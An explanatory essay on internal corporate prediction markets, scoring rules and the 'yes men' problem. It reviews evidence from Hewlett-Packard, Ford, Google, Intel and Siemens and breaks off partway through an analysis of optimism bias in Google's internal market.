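# Internal prediction markets and anonymous forecasting as checks on corporate optimism

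## What is an internal prediction market, and why would a company run one?

An internal prediction market is open only to members of an organisation, who trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A typical contract pays $1 if a product ships by a given date and nothing if it doesn't, and its current price serves as the traders' joint estimate of the chance that the product will ship by then. Companies including Hewlett-Packard, Google and Ford have run such markets on sales, deadlines, product quality and events outside the firm. Depending on the market, staff trade with real money or with an internal currency they can exchange for prizes.

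Companies usually run prediction markets because employees know things they do not tell their managers. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, trace part of the interest to the hope of recovering information that stays trapped in hierarchies for political reasons, such as employees' belief that they will be punished for bringing bad news. Suppose an engineer has known since June that a September launch is hopeless. She tells her team leader that the date is very tight. The team leader tells the director that the project is on track with some risk, and the director marks it green on a slide for the executive committee. Nobody has told an outright lie, but the committee books advertising for September.

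AI companies face the question now because their staff see test results and safety problems before outsiders do, while the companies have strong commercial reasons to release new systems quickly. If doubts about safety fail to reach senior managers, as doubts about deadlines do, anonymous staff forecasts are one conceivable way to inform them.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) attributes the green slide to pay rather than cowardice or vanity. When a firm rewards workers on a supervisor's subjective judgement, they gain by conforming to the supervisor's opinion. The firm uses these rewards because it needs to get them to work hard.

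Economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains why employees may tell a boss what he already believes. Suppose a boss needs to estimate some number X, such as the weeks of work left on a project. An employee investigates and reports an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder she works. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X, he can check her work only by comparing S with B. This is a reasonable check if she spends her effort on estimating X, because careful work brings S closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to B. But she can also spend her effort on finding out B. If her own work points to 20 weeks and she learns that the boss expects 12, reporting 20 will look like poor work and reporting 12 will look like good work. If she reports 12, the boss will mistake his own guess for independent confirmation.

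Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also concluded that the pull towards conformity causes inefficiency even among workers who do not mind risk, and that it probably leads firms to centralise more of their decisions. Later theorists disagreed about how far firms can avoid this problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that an optimal employment contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and truthful reports. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, studied an adviser who researches how much a firm should invest, and again found that paying for the research creates a motive to misreport it. The adviser overstates the size of her findings when the project is expensive and understates it when the project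 is cheap.

Hanson makes a different objection, that real bosses don't behave as the model predicts. A boss in Prendergast's position should hide his opinion until the last moment, because revealing it destroys his only check on the employee, but real bosses of yes-men tend to announce their views. Hanson guesses that their own bosses judge them in the same way, so a manager whose staff disagree with him looks incompetent. This is speculation, though it would explain why asking managers to welcome dissent changes so little.

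All of this assumes that nobody ever finds out X. For many business questions, though, the answer becomes clear on a known date, such as whether a product ships on schedule. A firm can then pay people according to the outcome, without using the boss's estimate. A prediction market is one way to do this. Employees still have a reason to agree with the boss, who decides their salaries and promotions, and the reward for agreeing is usually much larger than the reward for accuracy. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) points out that an employee may hesitate to bet against her own team for fear of insulting colleagues or angering management, which would leave the prices too optimistic.

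### One contract, from creation to resolution

A company might, for example, open a market in June on the contract "Project X ships by 30 September", worth $1 if true. Before anyone trades, the organiser has to write down the criteria for settling the bets, such as whether a trial version for ten friendly customers counts as shipping, whose record settles the matter, and what happens if the company cancels the project in August. Each participant gets a starting balance, and employees buy and sell through the summer as they learn things. Resolution is the ruling, under those criteria, on what happened and who gets paid. In October, each winning share pays its holder $1.

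*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), written for a company that was considering such a market, uses simple arithmetic to show why the price can be read as a probability. If the chance of shipping on time is p, the contract is worth $1 × p + $0 × (1 − p) on average, which is p dollars. An employee who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain by buying below 30 cents or selling above it. Trading stops when nobody sees a profit at the going price, and if that price is 30 cents, it is naturally read as a 30% chance of shipping on time.

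The market price can differ from traders' average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed a market in which traders disagree, care only about expected winnings and therefore stake their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. In such a market, a price of 30 cents means that traders holding 30% of the money put the chance above 30%. The average belief across all traders could lie anywhere between 9% and 51%. More generally, for a price π, the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π², a range that is narrow near 0 and 1 and widest at 0.5.

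Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people who stake everything on a small edge are an extreme case. If traders grow more cautious as they risk more of their wealth, in the way economists call logarithmic utility, and if rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, the price equals the average belief exactly. Under other common assumptions about risk, with beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, they found that the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. The gap grows as beliefs spread out and as the price nears 0 or 1. When beliefs vary with wealth, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth, which may be an improvement if the wealthier traders made their money by being right.

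Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to be right that, for ordinary traders, a mid-range price is a decent summary of what the traders think. But they also assume that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the market, and inside a company that assumption is a problem. It fails for an engineer whose bonus depends on the September date. She might bet against the date as insurance, which would push the price below what she believes, or bet on it to make her project look healthy. Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention the second possibility, and add that outsiders can profit from correcting such a price in a public market, whereas a company often has to keep them out for confidentiality. Fees and stale quotes can also separate a price from a probability, as *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) notes.

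Even a price that perfectly averages traders' beliefs will contain any mistake that everyone on the project shares, such as a wrong idea of how long testing takes.

### Trading with colleagues or with a formula

Trading is commonly organised in one of two ways. In a continuous double auction, employees trade with each other. The system lists bids (offers to buy at stated prices) and asks (offers to sell), and a trade happens when somebody accepts one. Suppose the best bid for Project X is 20 cents and the lowest ask is 60. An employee who puts the probability at 40% would expect to lose money at either price, so she can only post her own offer and wait. Berg and Proebsting (2009), who ran many markets at Microsoft, note in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* that such gaps are often wide enough to discourage trading, and that bids and asks put some people off altogether. In *A Utility Framework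 for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock (2012) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which few people join because few others are there. They add that posting an offer in a thin market gives away information with little chance of any benefit.

The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to buy or sell at a price it computes from past trades. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a family of these called market scoring rules, which still work when only one person turns up. The best-known member is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let Y be the number of "Yes" shares that traders hold and N the number of "No" shares, which pay $1 if the project misses its date. The program keeps track of a cost function,

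C = b × ln[exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b)]

where ln is the natural logarithm, exp(x) means e to the power x, and b is a constant that the organiser chooses. Anyone who buys shares pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of a Yes share is the rate at which C rises as Y rises:

Price of Yes = exp(Y/b) / [exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b)]

The price of No has the same form with N on top, so the two always add up to $1.

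If b is 100 and nobody holds any shares, Yes and No both cost 50 cents. The engineer who doubts the September date thinks the chance of shipping by then is 30%, so she buys No shares. Each fraction of a share she buys raises the price of the next. By the time she holds 84.73 shares, No costs 70 cents and Yes costs 30. She has paid 100 × (ln[1 + exp(0.8473)] − ln 2), or $51.08, which is about 60 cents a share. If the project is late, she collects $84.73 and makes $33.65. If it ships on time, she loses the $51.08. By her own odds, she expects to gain 0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08, or $8.23.

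If she exaggerated her belief by continuing to buy until Yes fell to 20 cents, her expected gain would drop to $5.41, because she would be paying more than 70 cents for extra shares she values at 70. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) states that, in general, a trader who is indifferent to risk and considers only the current trade will move the price to her own belief and stop there. A trader who dislikes risk stops earlier, and one who plans ahead might mislead her colleagues first to profit from their mistakes later.

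Suppose a colleague then sees the 30-cent price, thinks the chance is really 45%, and buys Yes shares until the price reaches 45 cents. He gets 64.66 shares for $24.12. The company has now taken in $75.20 from both traders. If the project is late, it pays out $84.73 and loses $9.53; if the project ships on time, it pays out $64.66 and gains $10.54. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, regardless of how many trades occur in between. With two outcomes and an even start, the loss can never exceed b × ln 2, here $69.31. This subsidy pays for information and gives a well-informed person a reason to trade even when nobody less informed is taking the other side.

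Choosing b is awkward because a single trade moves the price too much if b is low, and employees find that their trades hardly move it if b is high. Berg and Proebsting chose it by deciding where the price should end up if everybody put all their money on the same outcome. In their worked example, 20 traders with $10,000 of play money each forecast which of four ranges a product's sales will fall into, and prices run from $0 to $100. They want the price to reach $99 if all the money goes on one range, which gives a b of about 463. With that b, a trader who spends half her balance on a range priced at $25 raises its price to $32.67.

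Automated market makers of this type were central to early designs, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), but the major public platforms now use order books, which list bids and asks as in a double auction. Those platforms have enough traders for an order book to work, but a department with 20 potential traders does not. Under either method, prices reflect more than traders' beliefs. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that differences in pricing mechanism, fees and access can keep prices apart even when beliefs are identical.

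### Scoring people without a market

A company can also collect forecasts without trading by running a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities directly and earn a score once the outcome is known. Manski preferred a similar approach. He argued that asking people for their probabilities shows how much they disagree, which a market price does not show, and that an organiser can question a representative sample, whereas a market includes only people who choose to trade. He acknowledged that markets pay for accuracy and that surveys of expectations generally had not, and suggested using proper scoring rules to reward accuracy in surveys.

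A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Many rules that seem natural are not proper. Suppose the company fines each forecaster by the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a fine of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If she reports zero, she expects a fine of only 0.30, so the rule rewards her for reporting more certainty than she has.

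Squaring the distance cures this. With a belief of 30%, an honest report now carries an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, while reports of 10% and 50% both carry 0.25. In general the expected penalty for reporting r when one believes p is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p. The average of these squared differences over a set of questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts by one employee:

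| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Project X ships by 30 September | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Quarterly sales pass one million units | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The supplier delivers on time | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The security review ends by August | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A rival launches first | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.228 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so this employee did only slightly better than that. More than half of her total penalty comes from the rival's launch, which she thought unlikely. She may still be a good forecaster, because events with a 20% chance do happen, and five questions are far too few to judge her skill.

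With more questions, one can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The same check can show whether a company's staff are too optimistic. They are if, for example, they give a 70% chance to each of many outcomes that are good for the company, and only half of them happen.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If 8 of 20 projects ship on time, an employee who says 40% for every project is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 70% for ten projects, of which 7 ship on time, and 10% for the other ten, of which 1 does. But the first employee's Brier score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.15 (lower is better), and only the second helps management identify which projects are likely to be late.

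Hanson's market maker uses another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Each trader in effect replaces the previous forecast with her own, receives the score of her forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. The engineer raised the probability of a late project from 0.5 to 0.7, so if the project is late she wins 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or $33.65. The market and the poll are therefore more similar than they look. In practice, they differ because traders see and respond to each other's estimates, while a poll can collect estimates separately and leave the organiser to average them.

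### Markets, polls, surveys and hotlines

Most companies already have other channels for unwelcome news, and a forecasting system has to add something to them.

| Channel | What it collects | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal prediction market | Trades, which produce one price for the whole group | Moving the price towards what later happens |
| Prediction poll | A probability from each person | Accuracy, through a proper scoring rule |
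| Anonymous survey | Opinions, ratings and comments | Nothing that depends on later events |
| Reporting hotline | An account of a particular incident or breach, with evidence if there is any | Usually nothing for accuracy; the caller hopes for protection and action |

An anonymous survey removes some of the fear of speaking candidly, but it doesn't reward accuracy. An employee who ticks "very concerned" about the launch date loses nothing if she is wrong, and neither does a colleague who ticks "confident" out of loyalty. Management has no record of whose forecasts were accurate to help it distinguish between them. A market or a scored poll builds up that record, but paying or ranking people requires linking each forecast to an account, which makes anonymity harder to arrange than in a survey.

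A hotline is for reporting misconduct. If the engineer has seen a colleague falsify a test result, a call gives an investigator something to look into that afternoon, whereas the director would learn nothing about the test from seeing a contract fall from 50 cents to 30. But an unrealistic schedule breaks no rule and involves no incident or culprit, so employees who privately think September is unlikely have no reason to call a hotline.

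## Have company markets beaten official forecasts?

Company markets have beaten official forecasts in most published comparisons, though usually by a small margin. An official forecast is the figure or judgement that the organisation itself produces and plans by. Comparing the two is a sensible test for a manager deciding whether to run a market, but a weaker test of how much the staff know, because a market can beat a poor official forecast and still be badly wrong.

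### Eight comparisons at Hewlett-Packard

The best-known results come from a joint project of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories and the California Institute of Technology. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve markets that ran inside the company between October 1996 and May 1999. The first was on the size of a profit-sharing bonus, and the other eleven were on monthly sales of particular products. Most forecast outcomes three months ahead, because the company had little use for shorter-range forecasts.

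Between 7 and 26 people traded actively in each market. Most worked in marketing or finance, and the organisers chose them because each seemed likely to know something different, such as what a big client was planning or how HP meant to price a product. The organisers also recruited about five people from the laboratories who knew little or nothing about the product, to give the informed traders someone to trade with. Everyone received starting shares and cash, and nobody risked their own money. The markets were open for a week, at lunchtime and from 4.30 in the afternoon until 8 the next morning, because management did not want staff trading when they had urgent work.

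Each market split the possible outcomes into eight to ten ranges, with a contract on each range that paid $1 if the outcome fell inside it. To get a single sales forecast, Chen and Plott averaged each contract's price over the last half of the trades, scaled the averages to add up to 1, and treated the results as probabilities. (The raw prices added up to more than $1 in every market.) For example, if the ranges 0–100, 100–200 and 200–300 units had scaled prices of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the forecast would be the sum of each range's midpoint times its scaled price, or 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 250 = 160 units.

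HP had an official forecast for eight of the twelve events. Product A's figures are sales in dollars, and the others are units sold.

| Product and date of market | Official forecast | Market forecast | Actual sales | Official error | Market error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, November 1996 | 249 | 230 | 220 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B, January 1997 | 1,838 | 1,794 | 1,152 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 1,681 | 1,690 | 1,840 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
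| D, May 1997 | 1,501 | 1,512 | 2,210 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| B, May 1997 | 90 | 97 | 128 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| C, June 1997 | 2,084 | 1,861 | 2,002 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 1,786 | 1,746 | 1,788 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 119 | 125 | 166 | 28.3% | 24.9% |
| Average | | | | 22.0% | 19.8% |

The market came closer than the official forecast in six of the eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, the market would still come closer in at least six of eight about one time in seven, so the count alone is weak evidence. The market's average error was 19.8%, compared with 22.0% for the official forecast, but about half of that gain comes from product A, which the market forecast only one month ahead. Without product A, the averages are 22.0% for the market and 23.2% for the official forecast.

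Chen and Plott call the market "a considerable improvement" on the official forecast, which seems generous. Their own statistical test, which takes the size of the errors into account, gives a p-value of 0.084. That is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the market were no better. The calculation leaves out the highest range of sales, which has no upper limit and therefore no midpoint. Counting the probability in that range at its lower boundary reduces the market's average error to 18.4% and the p-value to 0.026, with most of the change coming from product E. Whether the result passes the customary 5% threshold therefore depends on how one treats a few percentage points of probability at the top of the scale.

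When HP's official forecast was badly wrong, the market's forecast was nearly as wrong. In January 1997 HP expected to sell 1,838 units of product B and sold 1,152. The market's forecast was 1,794, which reduced the 686-unit error by only 44 units. For product D in May, the official forecast was 709 units too low and the market's was 698 too low.

The market did better at showing which way the official forecast would miss. Chen and Plott checked whether actual sales landed on the side of the official forecast where more than half of the market's probability lay. They did in all eight cases, which would happen by luck only once in 256 tries. This is the strongest result in the paper, although two of the eight cases were close. The official forecast for product D in June missed by only two units, and the market's point forecast was on the wrong side of it. The case counts as a success because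 57% of the market's probability lay above the official figure. For product B in January, only 54% of the market's probability lay below the official forecast, which would have given a manager little warning that sales would fall more than a third short of it.

The two sets of forecasts may look so alike partly because they influenced each other. Traders did not see the official forecast until their market had closed, but Chen and Plott mention anecdotal evidence that HP's forecasters used the market's results more than once. If so, the official forecasts were better than they would have been without the market, and the table understates what the market contributed. Traders and forecasters also had access to much of the same information, because the trading page linked to HP's databases.

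The percentage errors of the market and the official forecast in the table have a correlation of about 0.99. Some of this is unavoidable, because if a competitor cuts its prices without warning, every forecast will miss in the same direction, however HP collects opinions internally. But with errors this similar, the HP markets give little support to the idea that staff were withholding knowledge that would have transformed the company's planning.

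The markets also didn't reveal optimistic management at HP, where official forecasts were too high three times and too low five times. HP used these forecasts to measure quotas and set pay. Salespeople who want an easy quota have a reason to keep expectations low, which is the opposite of reporting an unhealthy project as green. Eight forecasts are too few to show whether HP's salespeople kept expectations low.

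Chen and Plott also checked whether the market's probabilities, as distinct from its point forecasts, were reliable. If they were, about 10% of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution, 20% in the lowest fifth, and so on. The twelve outcomes did not differ significantly from this pattern (p = 0.80), but twelve are too few to reveal anything but gross miscalibration. Forecasts from the last three markets, which had 12 traders or fewer, missed actual sales by 49%, 53% and 10%, and there was no official forecast to compare them with.

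Later accounts have exaggerated these results. Hahn and Tetlock, in an article on using such markets in regulation, state that HP's markets beat official forecasts of printer sales 15 times out of 16, but the original paper reports six wins in eight. HP later ran markets on the price of computer memory chips three and six months ahead. According to Glenbrook's *Prediction Markets Improve Forecasting and Risk Management*, which summarises a 2008 newspaper article, an HP researcher said these markets were up to 70% more accurate than the company's traditional models. That figure is a best case, and a statement from the company that ran the market is much weaker evidence than a table of forecasts and outcomes.

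### A serious rival at Ford and easier ones elsewhere

Ford provides a better test than HP because it has long employed experts to forecast car sales and uses their forecasts to plan production and order parts. In 2010 its staff traded contracts whose value rose in proportion to a model's sales in a given week, so the price was a sales forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market's forecasts with the expert's for six models, including the F-150 pickup and the Focus, over 13 weeks. Ford's expert issued each forecast 11 days before the week began, and the researchers used the market price from immediately before the expert's forecast was issued. Few of the traders could have copied the expert, because Ford kept its official forecasts from nearly all of them.

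The market's mean squared error was about 25% lower than the expert's. Squaring enlarges the gap, and the market's typical error, measured in cars, was about 14% smaller. The result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the market was more accurate. The p-value was 0.104, so a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the market and the expert were equally accurate. The 78 comparisons also cover only 13 different weeks, and a bad week for the car trade can throw off the forecasts for all six models at once.

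Cowgill and Zitzewitz also ran a "horse race" regression, which finds the mix of two forecasts that best fits the actual outcomes. The market received a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, both several times larger than their margins of error. The expert evidently knew things that the market price had missed. Ford would have done best by blending the two forecasts, giving the market somewhat less than twice the expert's weight.

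The other comparisons in the same study look more conclusive, but they test the market against forecasts that were easier to beat. Google had no formal forecasts of most of the things its staff traded on, but the ranges in the contracts amount to forecasts. Before opening a market on, say, the number of Gmail users at the end of a quarter, the organisers asked Gmail's product manager to divide the possible numbers into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The boundaries therefore imply that the manager saw a 20% chance of a number below the first boundary and a 40% chance of one below the second, with a best guess somewhere in the middle range.

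Cowgill and Zitzewitz could make a similar comparison at a basic materials company that ran markets mainly on economic statistics, commodity prices and politics. They call it Firm X in their published 2015 paper but named it as Koch Industries in their 2013 draft. Some of its markets used ranges like Google's. Others had a single threshold, and the contract paid out if, for example, the unemployment rate came in above it. An expert had tried to set the threshold so that the odds were even. In about half of these single-threshold markets, the threshold was just the previous period's figure, and they left those markets out.

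| Company and subject | Rival forecast | Number of markets | Market's squared error as a share of the rival's | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford, weekly car sales | The company's sales expert | 78 | 74.2% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for its products | Ranges set by an expert | 52 | 72.7% | 0.00004 |
| Firm X, economic figures | Ranges set by an expert | 185 | 92.4% | 0.002 |
| Firm X, economic figures | Even-chance line set by an expert | 296 | 90.8% | 0.002 |

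Google's market did about as well against its rival forecasts as Ford's did, even though its prices leaned towards outcomes that were good for the company. Google's much smaller p-value doesn't make it the stronger case, because its market was compared with ranges that product managers drew up for a prediction market run by others, five at a time, while Ford's was compared with forecasts the company used to decide how many trucks to build. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that the people who set Google's ranges may have put less effort into them.

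The traders also saw the ranges before they made their first trade, so they began with the expert's opinion and could add whatever else they knew, including any news since the expert had set the ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz limited the advantage of this extra information by using only prices from the first 24 hours of trading, but the markets' design meant they couldn't remove the advantage of seeing the expert's opinion first. At Google and Firm X, unlike at Ford, the expert's forecast received no positive weight in regressions that also included the market price, as one would expect if traders had already absorbed everything in the ranges.

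Firm X's gains were small, at 8% to 9% in squared error and about half that in typical error. Its traders were unusually committed. The company picked 58 people with relevant expertise, and 57 took part, making an average of 220 trades each. They traded on events outside the company, some of which, such as the price of crude oil, already had a public futures market. Their success suggests that a few dozen well-informed people can pool their judgement usefully. It has little bearing on whether a market can reveal bad news about a company's own projects, because Firm X's managers had no way, and little reason, to punish anyone over outside events such as changes in the unemployment rate.

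### Sharing a prize at Intel

According to a May 2007 article by Jay Hopman of Intel, excerpted in Midas Oracle's *Intel Business Case*, the company had traced many bad forecasts to the way it gathered information from customers. The information was often biased by the time it had passed up through the sales, marketing and planning teams. Intel began looking for a remedy in 2005 and built a system with academic partners. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) later evaluated that system. Plott had also worked on HP's markets.

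In pari-mutuel betting, the system used at many racetracks, everyone who backed the winning horse shares the pool. In a company version, employees receive a budget to spend on tickets for different ranges of sales. Once the sales figure is known, those with tickets for the correct range divide the prize in proportion to the number they hold.

Suppose the prize is $1,000 and employees have bought 1,000 tickets, of which 400 are on a middle range and 100 on the highest. Each middle ticket pays $2.50 if that range wins, and each high ticket pays $10 if the highest wins. An employee who gives the middle range a 40% chance and the highest a 20% chance values a middle ticket at 0.4 × 2.50, or $1, and a high ticket at 0.2 × 10, or $2. She therefore buys high tickets, and each purchase splits that range's prize among more tickets. If everyone shared her view, they would keep moving money until the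 highest range held 20% of all the tickets. A high ticket would then be worth $1, the same as any other, and nobody would gain by switching. The share of tickets on each range can therefore serve as an estimate of its probability.

This arrangement avoids the problem of an empty market because nobody has to find a seller. Its usual weakness is that people gain by waiting to see where others put their tickets, and if everybody waits, the tickets reveal nothing. Gillen, Plott and Shum report that Intel's version gave participants incentives to reveal what they knew promptly. Strictly, it was not a prediction market, because participants did not trade with one another. Several readers made this objection when Midas Oracle, a website about prediction markets, presented Intel's article as proof that such markets work.

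Hopman reported that after about 18 months of trials, the new forecasts were at least as accurate as the official ones and, in the best case, had 20% less error. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts came within 2.7% of actual sales. The official forecasts were already off by only a few percent, so there was little room to improve. A 20% reduction, for example, would lower a 4% error to 3.2%.

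Hopman also noted that the two sets of forecasts were not independent. Intel had deliberately made the new system part of its regular forecasting process, which made sense for the business but made the system's benefit harder to measure. In a comment on Midas Oracle, Robin Hanson asked how many markets Intel had run, whether it had used final prices or averages, and whether either side could see the other's numbers. If Intel's planners read the group's forecast before settling on their own, the two could tie even though the group had contributed a lot. A tie could also mean that the group had contributed nothing, if its members were reading the planners' forecast.

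A later working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), found that the forecasts from the Intel experiment were very accurate at short horizons and beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say the experiment covered 46 combinations of product and period. If each counts as one contest, 59% is 27 wins, and 46 coin flips would produce at least 27 heads about 15% of the time. In the published version of the paper, Gillen, Plott and Shum say that the forecasts were "often" more accurate than Intel's own. The experiment's forecasts were most accurate close to the target date and for products that Intel sold directly to customers. A plausible reason for the greater accuracy on direct sales is that Intel's staff talk to those customers, whereas a distributor's orders partly reflect how much stock it has.

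Intel's results were much like HP's. The staff forecast won more often than it lost against a competent official forecast, but the gain was too small to justify running a chip company differently. It may still have been worth having. Hopman described the cost as remarkably low, and a small improvement in forecasts for a product that sells in the millions can prevent a good deal of unsold stock.

### Would a poll or a simple formula have done as well?

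Trading may not be the reason HP's markets beat the official forecast. The organisers also selected people from different parts of the business, paid them for accuracy, gave them a degree of anonymity and took a kind of average of their views. Any of these steps might have helped without a market. HP's study did not test this, which would have required asking a similar group for their estimates directly and comparing the results.

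Healy and colleagues (2010) tested in the laboratory how a double auction, the method HP used, performs when there are few traders and the information is complicated, as it tends to be inside companies. They compared it with three alternatives. When the information was complex, the auction did worse than an iterated poll, in which people state their estimates, see a summary of the group's estimates, and revise. HP's setting was similar. In its smallest market, 7 people traded contracts on eight ranges of sales, leaving few traders to set each price. But laboratory subjects have no boss to please, so the experiment cannot show which method would be less distorted by office politics.

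Simple statistical models can also be hard to beat. Goel and colleagues (2010) compared betting markets on professional American football and baseball with models that used only two or three pieces of information. The Las Vegas football market, which drew far more money and attention than any company's market, was only 3% more accurate than a simple model and 1% more accurate than a simple poll. Past a certain point, better methods add little accuracy because part of any outcome is unpredictable.

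Companies may well differ from football, where a season's results are public, because only two people in the sales department may know a large customer's plans. But the football figures suggest a test that a company could run cheaply. It could forecast next month's sales from the last few months' sales and the time of year, then check whether the market does better. If the market doesn't, its advantage over the official forecast mainly shows that the official forecast was poor and could have been fixed with a spreadsheet.

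### Questions with quick answers

Nearly all of these comparisons involve quantities that companies already count, over periods of weeks or months. Ford's market settled weekly, Google's ran quarterly, and most of HP's had a three-month horizon. Results such as Ford's weekly truck sales are not in dispute, so the organisers could pay winners promptly and traders could learn from their mistakes. That feedback appears to matter, because Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that early mispricing in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets faded as traders gained experience and as those with poor records traded less.

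A market at Siemens came closer to the problem of the green slide. Its traders predicted that the company would fail to deliver a software project on time, while the company's planning tools still suggested that it could meet the date. The traders were right, according to Wolfers and Zitzewitz's 2004 survey of prediction markets. Gerhard Ortner's 1998 report on the project deadline markets is the earliest company study that Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite.

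Employees are thought to keep this kind of news from their managers, and here a market revealed it. But a single deadline is weak evidence of accuracy. Software projects are late so often that someone with no inside knowledge could have made the same prediction and probably been right. A fair test would need many projects, including some that finished on time, to see whether the market's forecasts could distinguish those from the late ones.

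Even the Siemens question was settled within the bettors' working lives. In *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Weinhardt found little evidence in the literature about how markets perform on questions that take many years to settle. They ran two markets, one for experts and one for students, alongside a Delphi study, a structured series of expert surveys. They could examine how the two groups traded, but could not check either market's accuracy because the outcomes were too far in the future.

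## How optimistic were employees about their own company's projects?

Google's staff greatly overestimated the chance that the company's projects would finish on time, but they showed no clear optimism about how many people would use its products. This evidence is from the same internal market whose prices beat the product managers' ranges. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) gave the first account of the bias. Cowgill had helped to set up the market as a Google employee. Wolfers later left the project, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz included the Google material in the wider study of Google, Ford and Firm X, which they circulated as a draft in 2013 and published in 2015. The versions disagree in a few places about where the optimism lay and who was responsible for it.

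### Google's questions and the answers that counted as good news

Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,463 Google employees made 70,706 trades on 270 questions. The company opened about 27 questions a quarter and wrote them all to resolve by the quarter's end. Traders started over each quarter with equal balances of an artificial currency called Goobles. Any employee could see the prices on the home page of the company's intranet.

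The market dealt mainly with the company's quarterly targets, which Google calls Objectives and Key Results. One question was whether Google would launch a chat feature inside Gmail by the end of the quarter. The market covered more than 60% of these targets, and some of the others were too confidential to show all staff. A third of the questions were for fun, such as how well critics would rate a new Star Wars film. These were meant to attract traders to the serious questions.

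The traders were volunteers and did not represent the staff as a whole. Compared with employees in general, programmers were about two and a half times as common among traders, and subscribers to the company's poker email list were nearly four times as common. Traders had also worked at Google for longer than average. One trader wrote a robot that took part in about half of all trades. Many of these trades made a sure profit when the bids on all the answers to a question added up to more than the full payout. The trade count therefore overstates the number of human judgements behind the results.

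To measure optimism, Cowgill and Zitzewitz scored each answer by how good it was for Google, counting finishing on time, high demand and high quality as good. The best answer to each question scored +1 and the worst −1, with any others spaced evenly between them. Five ranges for the number of Gmail users, for example, scored −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They left out the fun questions and those where people might reasonably disagree about which outcome was better for Google, such as whether Apple would launch a computer with an Intel chip. That left 157 questions and 37,910 trades. They say the scoring involved few judgement calls, which seems right for questions about deadlines and sales.

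### An average price of 46% and a success rate of 20%

Fifty of the coded questions had only two answers, one good for Google and one bad. The good answer traded at 46% on average but turned out to be correct only about 20% of the time.

| Answer | Average price | Paid off | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Two-answer questions** | | | |
| Good for Google | 45.6% | 19.9% | −25.6 |
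| Bad for Google | 56.3% | 79.0% | +22.7 |
| **Five-answer questions** | | | |
| Best for Google | 24.4% | 27.0% | +2.7 |
| Second best | 27.1% | 24.6% | −2.5 |
| Middle | 29.6% | 17.9% | −11.8 |
| Second worst | 20.6% | 17.8% | −2.8 |
| Worst for Google | 16.2% | 23.6% | +7.4 |

A winning share paid one Gooble. Someone who bought 100 shares of the good answer at its average price would have spent 46 Goobles and got back 20 on average. A sceptic who bought 100 shares of the bad answer would have spent 56 and got back 79 on average, a return of about 40% within three months. Some overpricing is normal in a small market with volunteer traders, but this was large enough that anyone who noticed it could have made an easy profit.

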